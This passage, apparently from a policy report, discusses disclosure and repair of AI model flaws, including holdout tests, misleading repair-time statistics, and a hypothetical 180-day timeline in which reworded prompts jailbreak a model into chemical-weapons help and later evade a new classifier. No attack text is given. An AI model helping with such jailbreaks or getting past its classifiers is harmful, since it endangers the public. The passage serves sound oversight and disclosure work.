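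A developer that repeats old tests on a new model needs some tests that it has kept out of training. Cattell and colleagues suggest adding reported examples to both the training data and the test data. But a model trained on an example will probably refuse it, so passing that test shows little about other versions of the attack. An outside tester could keep a set of reworded examples that the developer's training staff never see.

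Outside testers can also speed up a repair. Burges Salmon attributes faster fixes to the deep access OpenAI gave AISI, which included models without the usual refusals and live signals from the classifiers. A company that fears a bad result can limit this access, so a commitment to independent verification should specify what access the tester will get.

A developer can make its published repair times look shorter by leaving out reports that are still open. Suppose it fixes eight reports in 10 days each and leaves two open for 300 days. The average for closed reports is 10 days, but it rises to 68 days if it includes the time the open reports have waited so far. Project Zero avoids this problem by listing overdue flaws separately, with the company, product and report date, so anyone can work out how long ago each was reported.

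Project Zero's page has a different weakness. The team moves reports marked "Working as Intended" or "Won't Fix" into the same table as fixed ones. If AI developers used this layout, their refusals could look like repairs. They should publish separate totals for flaws they have removed, mitigated, refused to fix and left open.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that governments could eventually base compulsory repair times on independent figures. Until then, a developer that misses its own target mainly risks embarrassment, unless it wrote the target into a safety framework that the law requires it to follow.

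### From report to day 180: an illustration

In a hypothetical case, Hanne reports a flaw to a developer that runs its own model, and tells the developer that a coordinator will publish a notice after 90 days if the flaw remains. She has signed no confidentiality agreement, and the developer's rules allow such deadlines. In one version of the case the flaw leaks customers' conversations, and in the other it is a jailbreak that gets the model to help with chemical weapons.

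| Day | Data leak | Weapons-related jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hanne reports the leak. The developer promises a fix by day 45. | Hanne reports the jailbreak, and also warns a second company whose model it affects. The developer promises a fix by day 45. |
| 45 | The developer marks the report "resolved". | The developer marks the report "resolved". |
| 50 | Using two accounts of her own, Hanne finds that the phone app still leaks. The developer reopens the report and sets a new date, day 80. | The model refuses Hanne's original messages, but 6 of 40 reworded versions work. The developer reopens the report and sets a new date, day 80. |
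| 80 | There is no new fix. A coordinator reproduces the leak. | There is no new fix. A coordinator reproduces the jailbreak and informs government testers in confidence. |
| 90 | The coordinator describes the leak's effect and advises customers to delete stored conversations. | The coordinator announces that a serious safeguard flaw has been open for 90 days. |
| 97 | The developer repairs the app. | The flaw remains. |
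| 104 | After a week of clean tests, Hanne publishes the full details. | The flaw remains. |
| 120 | Tests are still clean. | A new classifier cuts the success rate to 2 in 300. The coordinator changes the notice to "mitigated". |
| 150 | Tests are still clean. | The developer replaces the model. In a retest, 24 of 300 attempts succeed, and the developer reports that it has lost the repair. |
| 180 | The case is closed. | The flaw is open again. The coordinator updates the notice but keeps the method secret. |

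Hanne's retest on day 50 shows why the developer should not have called the jailbreak "resolved". If each reworded attempt has a 15 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. "Mitigated" is the right word on day 120, because an attacker with 100 attempts would still have about a 49 per cent chance.

The two versions differ on day 90 because customers can act on a warning about the leak. Hanne can also publish the leak's technical details soon after the repair. Project Zero's 30-day wait gives people time to install a patch, but here the developer controls the faulty part of the service and can fix it for everyone. The extra week is for checking that the repair works.

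On day 150, Hanne does not have to discover the lost repair herself, because the developer promised to retest. But the developer could have avoided reporting this bad news by skipping the test, so the coordinator should run its own test whenever the developer releases a new model.

By day 180, any stronger response Hanne could make to the jailbreak would also help attackers. The officials who have known about it since day 80 can press the developer to block a wider range of chemistry requests until the repair works again, although chemists would lose some legitimate help. The developer could also bring back the previous model, on which the classifier worked much better, and delay the new one for all its users.
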